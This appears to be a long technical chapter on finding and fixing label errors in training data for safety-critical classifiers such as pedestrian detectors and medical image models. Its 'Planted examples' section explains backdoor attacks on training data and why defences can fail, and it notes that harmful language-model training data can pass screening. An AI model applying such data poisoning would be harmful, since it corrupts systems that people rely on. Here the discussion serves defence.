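| A model's predictions | Most labels for each recognisable kind of example are right | The model learns to predict "benign" for this lesion type |
| Confident learning's class-by-class error rates | The chance of an error depends only on the true class | The errors depend on the lesion type |
| Votes among neighbours | Neighbours share a true class, and most of their labels are right | Neighbours share a true class and the same wrong label |

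The first assumption has a simple mathematical basis. Suppose the errors in a two-class dataset are symmetric, and each label is wrong with probability η, which is below one half. A classifier that is wrong on a share R of the examples then disagrees with a share of the recorded labels equal to

disagreement = R(1 − η) + (1 − R)η = η + (1 − 2η)R

Since 1 − 2η is positive, a classifier with a lower true error also has a lower expected disagreement with the faulty labels. Diochnos explains that a learner with enough data can therefore find a good classifier by minimising disagreement with the labels, even though some are randomly wrong.

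Systematic errors can reverse the ranking. In the second world, the annotators' rule is wrong on 1,000 of the 20,000 scans, or 5%.

| Rule | True error | Disagreement with labels, 10% random errors | Disagreement with labels, systematic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Annotators' rule | 5% | 14% | 0% |

A classifier tends to learn the correct rule when label errors are random, but it tends to learn the annotators' rule when errors are systematic, even with half as many wrong labels. Any check that relies on the trained model then favours the annotators' rule too. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* describes an example in which classifiers reproduced recurring mistakes.

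The second assumption, on which the exactness theorem of Northcutt and colleagues depends, can be written as

P(recorded label | true class, input) = P(recorded label | true class)

If the second world has 4,000 malignant scans in all, this gives each of them a 25% chance of being labelled "benign". The actual chance is 100% for the 1,000 scans of this type and 0% for the other 3,000.

### How many labels does it take to measure an error rate?

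A builder who cannot find the wrong labels can estimate how many there are only if the error rate is *identifiable*, which means that different error rates would always produce different distributions of observable data. The error rate for the lesion type is not identifiable, because it is 0% in one world and 100% in the other, yet the data are the same in both.

Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2023), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, study this for a single input X. They write T(X) for the table of probabilities that an example with input X receives each label, given each possible true class. Their example, applied here to lesions, has 70% of the labels for a certain appearance reading "benign", which can happen in at least two ways:

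- All such lesions are benign, and annotators mislabel 30% of them.
- Only 70% are benign, and annotators mislabel 10% of the benign ones and 23.3% of the malignant ones. The share labelled "benign" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.233 = 0.70.

One label per scan is not enough to tell these cases apart, however many scans there are. An *anchor point*, an input whose true class is certain, can tell them apart. If biopsies have established that every lesion with this appearance is benign, the 30% of labels that are "malignant" must be errors. But many methods select anchor points with a classifier trained on the recorded labels. In the second world, that classifier could be most confident about the 1,000 mislabelled scans.

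*Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) notes that even when errors depend only on the class, their rates cannot be identified from one label per example unless the builder makes structural assumptions about the data. For errors that depend on the input, *MIND* (2026) avoids the problem by assuming that the errors follow a limited number of patterns that the network can learn to separate. Both papers make their assumptions explicit, but a builder still has to justify them.

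Several labels per example can help. Liu and colleagues prove that three labels are both sufficient and necessary to identify T(X), under these conditions:

- **Independence.** Given the input and its true class, one annotator's label provides no further information about another's.
- **Identical error rates.** All the labels come from the same T(X).
- **Informative labels.** The rows of T(X) for the classes that are possible for X are linearly independent. With two classes, this means that annotators are more likely to answer "benign" for one class than for the other.
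- **Uncertainty.** At least two true classes are possible for X.

Even then, the result doesn't establish which class is which. An error rate of 20% produces the same data as an error rate of 80% with "benign" and "malignant" swapped, so the builders must also assume, for example, that annotators are right more often than wrong.

For two classes, fewer than three labels per example are not enough, because there are three unknowns, the share of benign cases and the error rate for each class. One label per example provides one number, the share of "benign" answers. Two labels provide two numbers, because the shares of examples with zero, one and two "benign" answers must add up to one. Three labels provide three. Under the conditions above, three labels are always enough, which follows from a theorem that Kruskal proved in the 1970s. For p labels that meet these conditions and K classes, the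 theorem requires pK ≥ 2K + p − 1. This holds for three labels whenever K is at least two, but never for two labels.

The theorem also assumes that the distribution of the three labels for X is known. The three labels for one scan are a single draw from that distribution, so builders have to pool many scans to estimate it. Pooling is valid only if the error rates are the same for every scan.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) lets annotators differ in skill but assumes that each one's error rates depend only on the true class. With two classes and three annotators, the model has seven unknowns (two error rates per annotator and the share of malignant cases), and the data provide seven independent numbers. Three informative annotators are enough to estimate these unknowns if their mistakes are independent given the class and the builders know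 which of the two inferred classes is malignant.

Two annotators can also be enough if a model's scores divide the scans into two groups with different shares of malignant cases, both classes occur in each group, and each annotator's error rates are the same in both groups. Each annotator must also be more likely to answer "malignant" for a malignant scan than for a benign one. The two groups then give six equations for six unknowns. For more than two classes, *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) reviews similar results for three annotators who have labelled enough examples in common, provided each annotator's table of error rates has an inverse.

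If each example has only one label, a builder can use its neighbours' labels as well. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) assumes that an example and its two nearest neighbours share a true class, so their three labels can serve as three labels of one example. Liu and colleagues report that this assumption held for more than 99% of examples with features learned from clean labels, and for roughly 80% with weaker features. The three examples must also have the same error rates, and their labels must be independent. Three lesions of the misunderstood type share a true class, but the same rule labels them all "benign".

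### Why a shared rule makes annotators dependent

Suppose three annotators each label 25% of the 4,000 malignant scans "benign". If their mistakes were independent, all three would mislabel the same scan in about 62 cases (1.6%). If their mistakes all came from the same wrong rule about one lesion type, all three would mislabel the same 1,000 scans.

If the two annotators' answers were independent given the class, the first annotator's answer on a malignant scan would not change the probability of the second's. Instead, the second annotator answers "benign" for 25% of all malignant scans, but for 100% of those that the first annotator called benign, because the shared rule makes both answers depend on the lesion type. If the annotators make no other mistakes, they agree on all 20,000 scans, and a method that assumes independence will estimate an error rate of zero.

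The theorem still does not apply if we look at only one lesion type. Every annotator then gives the same fixed answer, "benign". These answers are formally independent but not informative, because under this rule the annotators would give them whether the lesion was benign or malignant. The theorem also requires at least two possible classes, and all lesions of this type are malignant.

Hiring more annotators does not correct a mistake in the rule they all follow. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* describes how the error rate of the combined label falls exponentially as the number of annotators grows, when the annotators are independent and their error rates are known. But 100 annotators who learned from the same handbook can all repeat its mistake, so their errors are not independent.

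Annotators can share a bias even without a handbook. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) found that annotators from different demographic groups tended to show different biases when classifying text. An example's content can also mislead all annotators in the same direction. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) therefore has to assume that a text influences its annotators only through its true label, so that no other feature of the text makes mistakes more likely. In an earlier version of their paper, Liu and colleagues caution that labels from several models are also likely to be dependent because the models are trained similarly.

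Hanada and Futami show that a model's probabilities can appear to improve while becoming less accurate. Using CIFAR-10N, they adjusted a model's probabilities to match three online workers' average answers on whether each picture showed an animal or a vehicle. The average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 2.8 to 0.45 percentage points when measured against the workers' answers, but grew when measured against the original reference labels. Their correction for annotator errors reversed both changes, although nobody had verified that its independence assumption held for these workers.

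An additional source of labels is most useful when its mistakes have different causes from those in the existing labels. For the lesions, a biopsy is such a source. When annotators overlook a pedestrian because the camera image is too dark, a thermal camera or LiDAR could be such a source, since neither needs daylight. But no sensor can determine whether a scooter rider counts as a "vehicle" or a "pedestrian", so the builders need a written labelling rule for that.

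### Correct labels with a misleading cue

A model can learn the wrong pattern from a dataset even if every label is right. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 chest X-rays from hospital A, where 90% of the patients have pneumonia, and 1,000 from hospital B, where 10% do. Each hospital prints its own marker in the corner of the image. A model that uses only the marker, and predicts pneumonia for every patient at hospital A and none at hospital B, would be right for 90% of these images but useless at a third hospital.

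A check for label errors would make this problem worse. If the check's auxiliary model relies on the marker, its predictions will differ from the labels of the 100 healthy patients at A and the 100 pneumonia patients at B. All 200 labels are correct, and these are the examples that could teach a model not to rely on the marker.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists cues that researchers have found medical models using, including the site where an X-ray was taken, the make of an MRI scanner, surgical marks on skin and chest drains. A chest drain shows that a doctor has already treated the patient, so a model that relies on it may miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. Some cues are not obvious to people, so a reviewer could look at every image and not notice them.

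Removing the known cues may not be enough. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* studied models that distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia on X-rays. The researchers had removed large age differences between the patient groups, avoided artefacts from low-resolution documents and cropped the images to the lungs, but the models could still use differences between the data sources. One of several possible reasons the paper suggests is that a hospital might have used a dedicated machine for its COVID-19 ward. Builders also cannot count on finding such cues in the accompanying records. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) considers it impractical to track every potential cue, because hospitals collect metadata and label images inconsistently.

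*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a cue in the data is not proof that a model uses it. In one experiment the review describes, a researcher took features from a pathology model and suppressed information about which hospital an image came from. The AUC for recognising the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for recognising the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so the disease was still recognisable with much less information about the hospital. But the review also warns that suppressing differences between hospitals may remove medically relevant information when those differences are real, such as in how severe their patients' disease is. The training images alone may not show whether a difference between hospitals is medically relevant.

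Builders can learn more by testing the model on data where the cue and the disease no longer occur together. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) compared performance across three hospital systems using 158,323 chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. The 2026 review cites their work as evidence that performance can drop between hospitals. Imaging the same patients on a second machine would be a more direct test. If the prediction changes when only the machine has changed, the model is relying on something other than the disease.

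### Cases that nobody collected

The checks flag examples in the dataset, so they cannot flag a case that the dataset does not contain. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) treats the real system, the data and the model as three overlapping sets. A mislabelled example can belong to all three, whereas a missing case belongs only to the real system.

Rare cases can be missing by chance. If a kind of case makes up a share p of what the classifier will meet, the probability that n randomly collected examples include none of it is

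P(none) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a case occurs once in 10,000, a randomly collected dataset of 20,000 examples has a 13.5% chance of containing no example of it. That chance can be much higher if the collection is not random, for example because the recording cars never drove at night.

Inspecting a dataset cannot reveal which of its gaps are dangerous. The same set of labelled street scenes without snow may be adequate for a car sold only in Singapore but is a hazard for one sold in Norway.

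The outside information in this case is a *coverage analysis*. The builders list the conditions that the classifier will face in use, combine them, and count the examples of each combination. With three kinds of light, three kinds of weather and five kinds of road user, there are 45 combinations. If the count for wheelchair users in the rain at night is zero, the builders know to collect those examples next. The list has to come from sources such as accident reports, maps and people who know the place of use. If the builders took it from the dataset's own labels, it would have the same gaps. For example, one of Saeeda and colleagues' interviewees described an American class list without trams, and a coverage table based on that list would also have left out trams.

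Even a good list of conditions can produce too many combinations to cover: ten conditions with three values each give 59,049, more than many datasets could fill. Builders must then decide which combinations matter most, and the list will still omit any hazard that nobody thought of.

### Planted examples

Someone could also tamper with the data on purpose. In a *backdoor attack*, an attacker plants training examples that make the model give a chosen answer when a particular pattern appears, while it still works normally on ordinary inputs. The planted examples can have plausible labels and lie among normal data, so checks for wrong labels and outliers may miss them.

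*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a planted pattern in a dataset is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature. For instance, models trained on CIFAR-10 associate antlers with deer, so antlers on another animal make the prediction "deer" more likely, just as a backdoor would, although nobody planted the association.

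Defences therefore rely on assumptions too, and Khaddaj and colleagues set out where the main ones fail.

| Assumption behind the defence | When the defence can fail |
|---|---|
| Planted and normal examples are separate in a network's features | The planted examples lie among the normal ones |
| The pattern has a known kind of size or shape | The pattern is of another kind |
| Planted examples do not help the model classify normal ones | The planted examples are consistent with normal data |
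| Every feature the model needs occurs in more examples than an attacker could plant | Some important features are rare |

The last assumption is a particular problem for safety. It can support a mathematical guarantee that no attack below a certain size will succeed, but many important features occur in only a few examples. According to Khaddaj and colleagues, a defence based on this assumption can guarantee protection against only a limited number of planted examples if the model is to stay competitively accurate.

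Their own defence assumes that the planted pattern is the strongest feature in the dataset. To measure a feature's strength, they define g(k) as a model's average output for examples with the feature when its training data include k other examples of it. The strength is then

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

which is the effect of adding one more such example. The method flags the examples that contain the strongest feature. It comes with theoretical guarantees if the assumption holds, and it worked against a range of standard attacks. But Khaddaj and colleagues mention a rare dog breed as a natural feature for which one more picture makes a large difference. Pictures of wheelchair users could be just as influential in a pedestrian dataset, and the method might flag them too.

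Screening can fail for text too: researchers reported in late 2026 that harmful training data for language models can pass it.

To expose planted examples, builders need records of where each example came from. They can compare the training files with the originals in a hospital's archive, or compare camera images with a second sensor's recordings from the same moment. A mismatch would reveal an altered file, and a file with no original would need an explanation. This works only if the attacker could not change the originals too, so the people who can edit the training data should not also control the archive.

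## What happens when flagged examples are relabelled or removed?

After a check flags an example, someone has to decide what to do with it. Five flagged examples from the pedestrian detector's training data show the usual outcomes.

| Flagged cut-out and its label | What the reviewer finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair user at night, "pedestrian" | The label is right | Confirm the label and keep the example |
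| Woman crossing in daylight, "background" | The label is wrong and the right class is obvious | Relabel |
| Dark shape eighty metres away, "pedestrian" | Seven annotators say pedestrian, four say cyclist | Keep with a soft label |
| Blurred scene, "vehicle" | The lens was cracked | Remove, and check other images from that camera |
| Person on a scooter, "vehicle" | The labelling rules do not cover scooters | Send to an expert who can settle the rule |

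Bäuerle, Neumann and Ropinski (2018), in *Classifier-Guided Visual Correction of Noisy Labels for Image Classification Tasks*, prefer correction to removal because removal makes a dataset smaller and possibly less diverse. Their tool shows reviewers the labels that a trained classifier contradicts. Later rounds can skip examples that someone has already inspected. This saves time, but if a reviewer confirms a wrong label, nobody may look at it again.

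### Annotators tend to accept a suggested label

A reviewer usually sees the recorded label, the model's preferred label, or both, and either can influence the answer. Penquitt and colleagues showed annotators a suggested class for each object. To measure the effect of the suggestion, they also collected answers without one for a small set of objects. The table shows how much the suggestion changed the share of answers that chose the suggested class, and how much of that change remained after a statistical correction.

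| Objects | Change due to suggestion (percentage points) | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI street scenes | −1.8 | −1.5 |
| COCO, animals | +4.5 | +3.5 |
| Cityscapes street scenes | +6.1 | +5.5 |
| VOC everyday photographs | +7.0 | +3.2 |
| COCO, kitchen objects | +16.8 | +7.2 |

The effect was largest for kitchen objects in COCO, a set of everyday photographs, and absent in KITTI. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how ambiguous the objects look and how distinct the classes are. Classes of road users are fairly distinct, but the road users that a check flags often look ambiguous.

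Adding annotators does not remove this bias. Suppose half of all people would call an object a bowl if nobody suggested a class. Among 11 annotators, "bowl" would then win a majority half the time. If suggesting "bowl" raises the probability of that answer by 16.8 points, to 66.8%, "bowl" wins 88% of the time, and more annotators would raise that percentage further.

The correction comes from *Label Smarter, Not Harder* (2023), which simulates annotators who sometimes simply accept the suggestion. In the simplest model of this kind, a share a of annotators accept it without judging, and the rest answer as they would have done anyway. If s is the suggested class's share without any suggestion, then

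observed share = a + (1 − a)s, so s = (observed share − a) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.2 and an observed share of 60%, the corrected share is 50%. A builder can estimate a only by asking annotators about some objects without showing them a suggestion. One value of a may not fit every kind of object.

Other evidence is more reassuring. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), two groups of students accepted between 68% and 73% of the suggested labels, and the rates barely changed between rounds. The researchers conclude that annotators who see good suggestions remain critical. The stable rate suggests that the students were not becoming more trusting, but it doesn't show how many wrong suggestions they accepted.

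Relabelling may also leave the error rate unchanged. Experts checked samples of Penquitt and colleagues' new annotations and found wrong classes for 3.5% of objects in KITTI, compared with 3.4% in the original labels, and 3.9% in Cityscapes, compared with 2.4%. Neither difference is statistically significant. The new annotations included many objects that the old ones had missed, but there is no sign that collecting at least 11 votes per object made the classes more accurate. Builders can avoid steering reviewers by asking them to classify a flagged image before showing them the recorded label or the model's answer.

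### How well do AI judges recognise wrong labels?

Models that accept both images and text can now review flags too. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) tested two of them, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, as part of a study of test sets built from images that classifiers get wrong. Each model received one image, its recorded class and up to four alternatives that other classifiers had proposed, with a dictionary definition of each class. It could answer that the label was correct, the label was wrong, no ImageNet class fitted, or the image was unclear. Guo counted a label as wrong only if both models rejected it.

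The reference answers for ImageNet pictures came from a complete human relabelling. One volunteer judged 200 pictures from each of two other sets without seeing any model's output. The table gives 95% intervals where Guo reports them.

| Images | Reference | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, random | Full relabelling | 0.68 | 0.47 (0.28 to 0.65) |
| ImageNet, misclassified by all of eight classifiers | Full relabelling | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.89) | 0.66 (0.58 to 0.73) |
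| ImageNet, misclassified by CLIP in all of 324 crops | Full relabelling | 0.90 | 0.72 (0.62 to 0.81) |
| ImageNet-Hard, pictures taken from ImageNet | Full relabelling | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet-Hard, sketches and other sources | One volunteer | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet-A | One volunteer | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The judges' recall was 0.65 on part of ImageNet-Hard but 0.07 on ImageNet-A, although both are collections of pictures that classifiers found difficult. On ImageNet-A, the judges found only one of 14 wrong labels, so the true recall could be as high as about 0.34. The ImageNet-Hard figure is based on about 58 wrong labels, which gives an interval of roughly 0.53 to 0.76. Even with such a small sample, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. One possible reason is that people had already picked clear, single-object pictures for ImageNet-A, which may have removed the errors that are easiest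 to recognise.

The volunteer also made mistakes. Guo mixed in 30 images whose labels were already known to be right or wrong. The volunteer accepted four of the 14 wrong labels they gave a verdict on (29%), but rejected no correct ones. If three such reviewers made mistakes independently, a majority vote would accept 20% of wrong labels, and more if the reviewers tended to make the same mistakes.

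Reviewers can correct only the errors that a check has flagged, so the share of all errors they correct is the check's recall multiplied by their own. In the earlier example, the check flagged 210 of 300 wrong labels, a recall of 70%. If reviewers recognise 71% of those, as the volunteer did, they correct about 149, or half of all the errors. AI judges with a recall of 65% would correct about 137, and those with a recall of 7% would correct about 15, or 5% of all the errors. Reporting only the check's recall would therefore overstate how many errors were corrected.

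The number of labels flagged also depends on how the judges' verdicts are combined. In a sample of ImageNet-A, both judges rejected 4.0% of the labels, and at least one rejected 15.8%. The volunteer judged 10% of the labels wrong. A builder who sends an image to a person when either judge objects will have more images reviewed, but won't miss an error just because the judges disagree. Guo recommends measuring the judges' error rates on the same kind of images before relying on the judges. For a pedestrian detector, that means images from the car's own cameras, including rare cases.

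### Spending experts' time where it helps most

Labelling medical data often requires specialists, whose time is scarce. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of 112,000 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, whose labels came from software that read the radiologists' reports. One team of expert radiologists later reviewed 4,500 of them, and another project relabelled 30,000. Difficult images can need several experts to reach a consensus.

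Bernhardt and colleagues therefore rank images by how likely the label is to be wrong and how easily reviewers will agree on a new one:

score = cross-entropy of the recorded label − entropy of the model's prediction

The table works this out for four X-rays labelled "no pneumonia".

| Model's probability of pneumonia | Cross-entropy | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 2.80 |
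| 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 |

Annotators label the image with the highest score, one at a time, until one label has a majority, and then move on to the next image. The builders can retrain the model on the corrected labels as the work proceeds.

Researchers simulated relabelling on 26,600 chest X-rays, 12.7% of them mislabelled, by drawing each new annotation from the answers that real annotators had given. Even when an ordinary network ranked the X-rays for review, they needed only a third as many new annotations as random review to reach 90% correct labels. In the best case, ranking was four times as effective as random review.

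Corrected labels also improved the classifiers. A network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10H photographs reached 73.6% accuracy when all the labels were right, but 64.1% when 30% were wrong. After simulated reviewers relabelled about a third of the images in the set with wrong labels, accuracy rose to 68.4%, or to 70.9% with a better ranking model.

Mislabelled validation examples also need to be relabelled or removed. In another test, 40% of the training and validation labels were wrong. One classifier scored 46.5% on the faulty validation set and 65.8% on correct labels, while another scored 45.9% and 69.9%. A builder who chose between them using the faulty labels would have deployed the worse classifier.

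This ranking is designed to correct as many labels as possible for a given number of annotations, which is a weakness for safety. A mislabelled example of a wheelchair user gets a score near zero if the model's probabilities are evenly divided, so it is reviewed only after hundreds of easy corrections. If the annotation budget runs out first, the error stays in the data. Builders can set aside part of the budget for rare groups and for mistakes with severe consequences.

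Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, gave a language model a larger role. Their data are two collections of English sentences paired with translations into formal logic. A human audit had found about 42% of the translations wrong in each collection. The model classified each translation as right, wrong or uncertain, and proposed replacements for those it classified as wrong or uncertain. Reviewers then checked the uncertain translations first, the wrong ones next and the right ones last.

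These tests used a simulated reviewer that corrected every error in the examples it checked. With the best model, the first collection reached 90% accuracy after the reviewer had checked 20% of it, and the second after 5%. Checking examples at random would have required reviewing 76% of each collection.

Better ordering accounts for only part of this gain. In the second collection, 58 of the 100 translations were right at the start. Five reviews can correct at most five translations, which would raise that number to 63. The model must have corrected at least 27 more by replacing them, without anyone checking the result.

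That works when 42% of the data are wrong, but a carefully built safety dataset has far fewer errors. Brunello and colleagues also ran their method on 213 translations that were already correct, and accuracy fell by up to 5%, depending on the model. If a method made 5% of the correct labels wrong in a dataset of 100,000 with 1% wrong to begin with, it would add almost 5,000 errors and could remove at most 1,000. In such a dataset, a person should approve the model's replacements before they are used.

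A builder could also keep only the translations that the model classified as correct. These made up about half of each collection, and more than 97% of them were correct. But Brunello and colleagues warn that this may discard the hardest examples, which is the main danger of removing examples in general.

### Why rare examples look like mistakes

The number of similar examples determines how much a builder can conclude when a label differs from a model's prediction. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four situations.

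| Similar examples | Their labels | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Many | Nearly all the same | An example with a different label is probably wrong |
| Many | Evenly divided between two classes | The examples are ambiguous, and neither label is an error |
| Few | All the same | The shared label may be right, but the evidence is thin |
| Few | Divided | The data alone cannot separate a rare case from a mistake |

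A wheelchair user at night may well be in the last situation. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why a model needs such examples even though it can learn them only by memorising their labels. His measure of memorisation compares a model trained with an example to one trained without it:

memorisation = P(model predicts the label, if trained with the example) − P(model predicts the label, if trained without it)

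Suppose these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.15 for the wheelchair user, labelled "pedestrian", and 0.90 and 0.05 for an unusual-looking pedestrian labelled "cyclist". The memorisation scores are then 0.80 and 0.85. Both labels are hard to predict from the rest of the data, but only the wheelchair user's label is correct.

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of small groups, such as pedestrians in wheelchairs or pedestrians carrying ladders. Many natural datasets have a *long tail*, meaning that a large share of the examples come from rare groups. In a dataset of n examples, some of these groups will appear exactly once. If such a group makes up about 1/n of the data the model will be used on, memorising its single example can help the model classify the whole group correctly. If the group is far rarer, memorising the example barely improves overall accuracy. Nobody can distinguish these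 two cases from a single example, so a model that ignores all single examples also loses the useful ones.

The argument leads to a lower bound on the expected error:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × expected number of single examples the model gets wrong

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is a group's share of all cases, E averages over the possible shares, and τ is the expected share of a group that has appeared exactly once in the data. Feldman calculates τ for 50,000 groups and n = 50,000 examples, with the second most common group half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. In this case, τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their group. With ten equally common classes, a model that does not fit these examples has an error rate about seven percentage points higher than necessary.

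Feldman's theorem covers models that fail to fit such examples, but deleting the examples has the same effect, since a model cannot memorise a label that isn't in its training data. By the same argument, deleting a mislabelled example is harmless if its group has many correctly labelled members, because the model can infer the right class from them, and memorising the wrong label may do harm. If an example is the only one from its group, fitting its label helps only if that label is more likely to be right than any other, and the benefit shrinks as the label becomes less certain.

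Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on photographs in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of CIFAR-100. For each training image, they compared how networks trained with and without it performed on that image and on every test image. They looked for memorised training images that raised the probability of a correct answer on a particular test image by at least 0.15.

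They found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 test images. For 774 of those images, only one training image had an effect that large. They then removed the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, and trained again.

| Accuracy on | All training images | Influential images removed |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 test images | 76.1% | 73.5% |
| The 888 influenced test images | 72.1% | 45.4% |

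Nearly all of the overall loss came from the 888 images. This is strong evidence that single training images can matter. However, a label check that removed 2% of the data would not always cause a loss this large, because Feldman and Zhang chose the removed training images for their effect on this test set, and some of the most influential were near copies of test images.

The experiment also suggests how to tell a useful rare example from a mistake. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, points out that both strongly affect the model's prediction for the example itself, but only the useful one helps the model predict another example. A builder could therefore keep a flagged image if it improves predictions on correctly labelled test images of similar cases. This requires having such test images for rare cases and, with Feldman and Zhang's method, training thousands of networks.

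*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory, suggesting that memorised rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of their features. However, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) states that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets, and that memorisation can make a model worse when many labels are wrong.

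### How removal affects small groups

In a hypothetical dataset of 100,000 images, 200 show wheelchair users, and a rule removes the 2% of all images with the most suspicious labels.

| | All images | Wheelchair users |
|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 100,000 | 200 |
| Removed | 2,000 (2%) | 120 (60%) |
| Left | 98,000 | 80 |

Removing 2% of the examples at random would have taken out about four pictures of wheelchair users, but the rule removed 120. Suppose that 1,500 of the 2,000 removed labels were wrong, but only ten of the 120 on wheelchair users. The rule's precision is then 75% overall and 8% for wheelchair users, and the detector has lost 110 correctly labelled training examples of them.

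The damage would barely change the usual test score. If wheelchair users make up 0.2% of the test images and the detector's accuracy on them falls from 80% to 50%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.06 percentage points. If cleaner labels also raise accuracy on everyone else by half a percentage point, the builders will see overall accuracy rise.

*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) warns that filtering might remove a minority class or group from a dataset entirely. Brodley and Friedl's filter removed nearly all the examples of severe bush fires.

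Data pruning, which shrinks a dataset to save computation rather than to remove errors, provides more evidence. In *DRoP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) compared several pruning methods. One keeps the examples whose predicted probabilities vary most during training, which resemble the high-variability examples in dataset cartography. This method arguably gave the best average accuracy for one type of network on CIFAR-100 and another on ImageNet, but very poor accuracy on the worst class. When it kept only 10% of CIFAR-100, it removed entire classes. *RCAP* (2026) reports that more recent methods, which reselect examples during training, still do not account for accuracy on the worst group.

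Removing 90% of a dataset is far more drastic than cleaning it. Vysogorets and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which pruning that kept 80–90% of the data improved the weakest classes, but this is not evidence that removing suspicious examples is safe for weak classes. The study used a score designed to discard the easiest examples, whereas a check for label errors discards those whose labels agree least with the model's predictions.

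Even with perfect labels, the training data that give the best average accuracy may not give the best accuracy on the weakest class. Vysogorets and colleagues consider two equally common classes, one twice as spread out as the other. The boundary with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the compact class and 12.1% of the spread-out one, an average of 8.5%. Another boundary misclassifies 9.1% of each, but training needs twice as many examples of the spread-out class as of the compact one to produce it. The researchers' pruning method follows this idea by setting a quota for each class according to its error rate on validation data, then removing examples at random within the class. A builder could use the same quotas to limit how many flagged examples are removed from each class, but they would not protect a group within a class, such as wheelchair users among pedestrians.

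### When removal does help

Removing flagged examples can raise overall accuracy even if the check makes mistakes. When Pleiss and colleagues used the area under the margin to remove 17% of WebVision50, a set of photographs with labels from the web, test error fell by 1.6 percentage points. Removing 13% of CIFAR-100 lowered test error on that dataset by 1.2 points. Some of the removed images must have been correctly labelled, but losing them does little harm when a dataset has thousands of similar photographs, and removing each mislabelled image helps slightly because it no longer trains the model towards a wrong answer. Pruning ambiguous pedestrians, as described earlier, also improved the detector's main score, though it lowered recall.

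Removing or relabelling flagged examples does not always improve a classifier. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) describes tests of a classifier that predicts which phone apps will disappear from Google's store, using 870,514 apps. The researchers tried three checks and found 7,598 apps that all three flagged. Removing those apps lowered the classifier's AUC by 0.0003, and reversing their labels did not help either. Removing the larger group that one check had flagged lowered the AUC by 0.023. The researchers blame the loss of useful examples. They add that the test labels contain the same kinds of error as the training labels, so the test could not show the full benefit of cleaning.

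These results are compatible because they come from different conditions. Removal is most likely to help when many labels are wrong, similar correct examples are plentiful, and reviewing the flags is impractical. Datasets of web photographs often meet all three conditions. A carefully labelled safety-critical dataset is likely to have fewer wrong labels and to have plenty of similar examples only for its common cases, and its builders can usually review some of the flags.

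Guo's ImageNet results show that automatic removal would discard correctly labelled images along with mislabelled ones. Each of 66 classifiers misclassified the same 1,892 of the 50,000 validation images. Among the 1,833 that human relabelling could settle, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. A further 204 images, or 11%, showed a single, correctly labelled object. Deleting every image that all 66 classifiers misclassified would have removed mostly mislabelled images, but also those 204.

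Before deleting anything, builders can count the flagged examples in each class and in each group known to be at risk. They can also train the classifier with and without the flagged examples and compare recall for each group on labels that experts have checked. For a very small group, this comparison may be too uncertain to be useful, but there are few enough flagged pictures to review by hand. One reviewer could check the 120 flagged pictures of wheelchair users in two hours, at a minute each.

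## What may a safety argument claim after the data has been checked?

Once reviewers have dealt with the flagged examples, the builders have to explain to a regulator or an independent assessor why the dataset is good enough. They do this in a safety argument, which links each claim about a product's safety to the evidence for it. Few builders could defend the claim that all their labels are right, because the checks miss many real errors. Builders may be able to defend an upper limit on the number of wrong labels, but they need a way to measure that number and a reason to consider the limit acceptable.

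### What standards and laws ask for

For road vehicles, the main text is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It covers AI in the safety-related electronics of mass-produced vehicles other than mopeds. ISO has marked this edition for revision but has not yet published a replacement.

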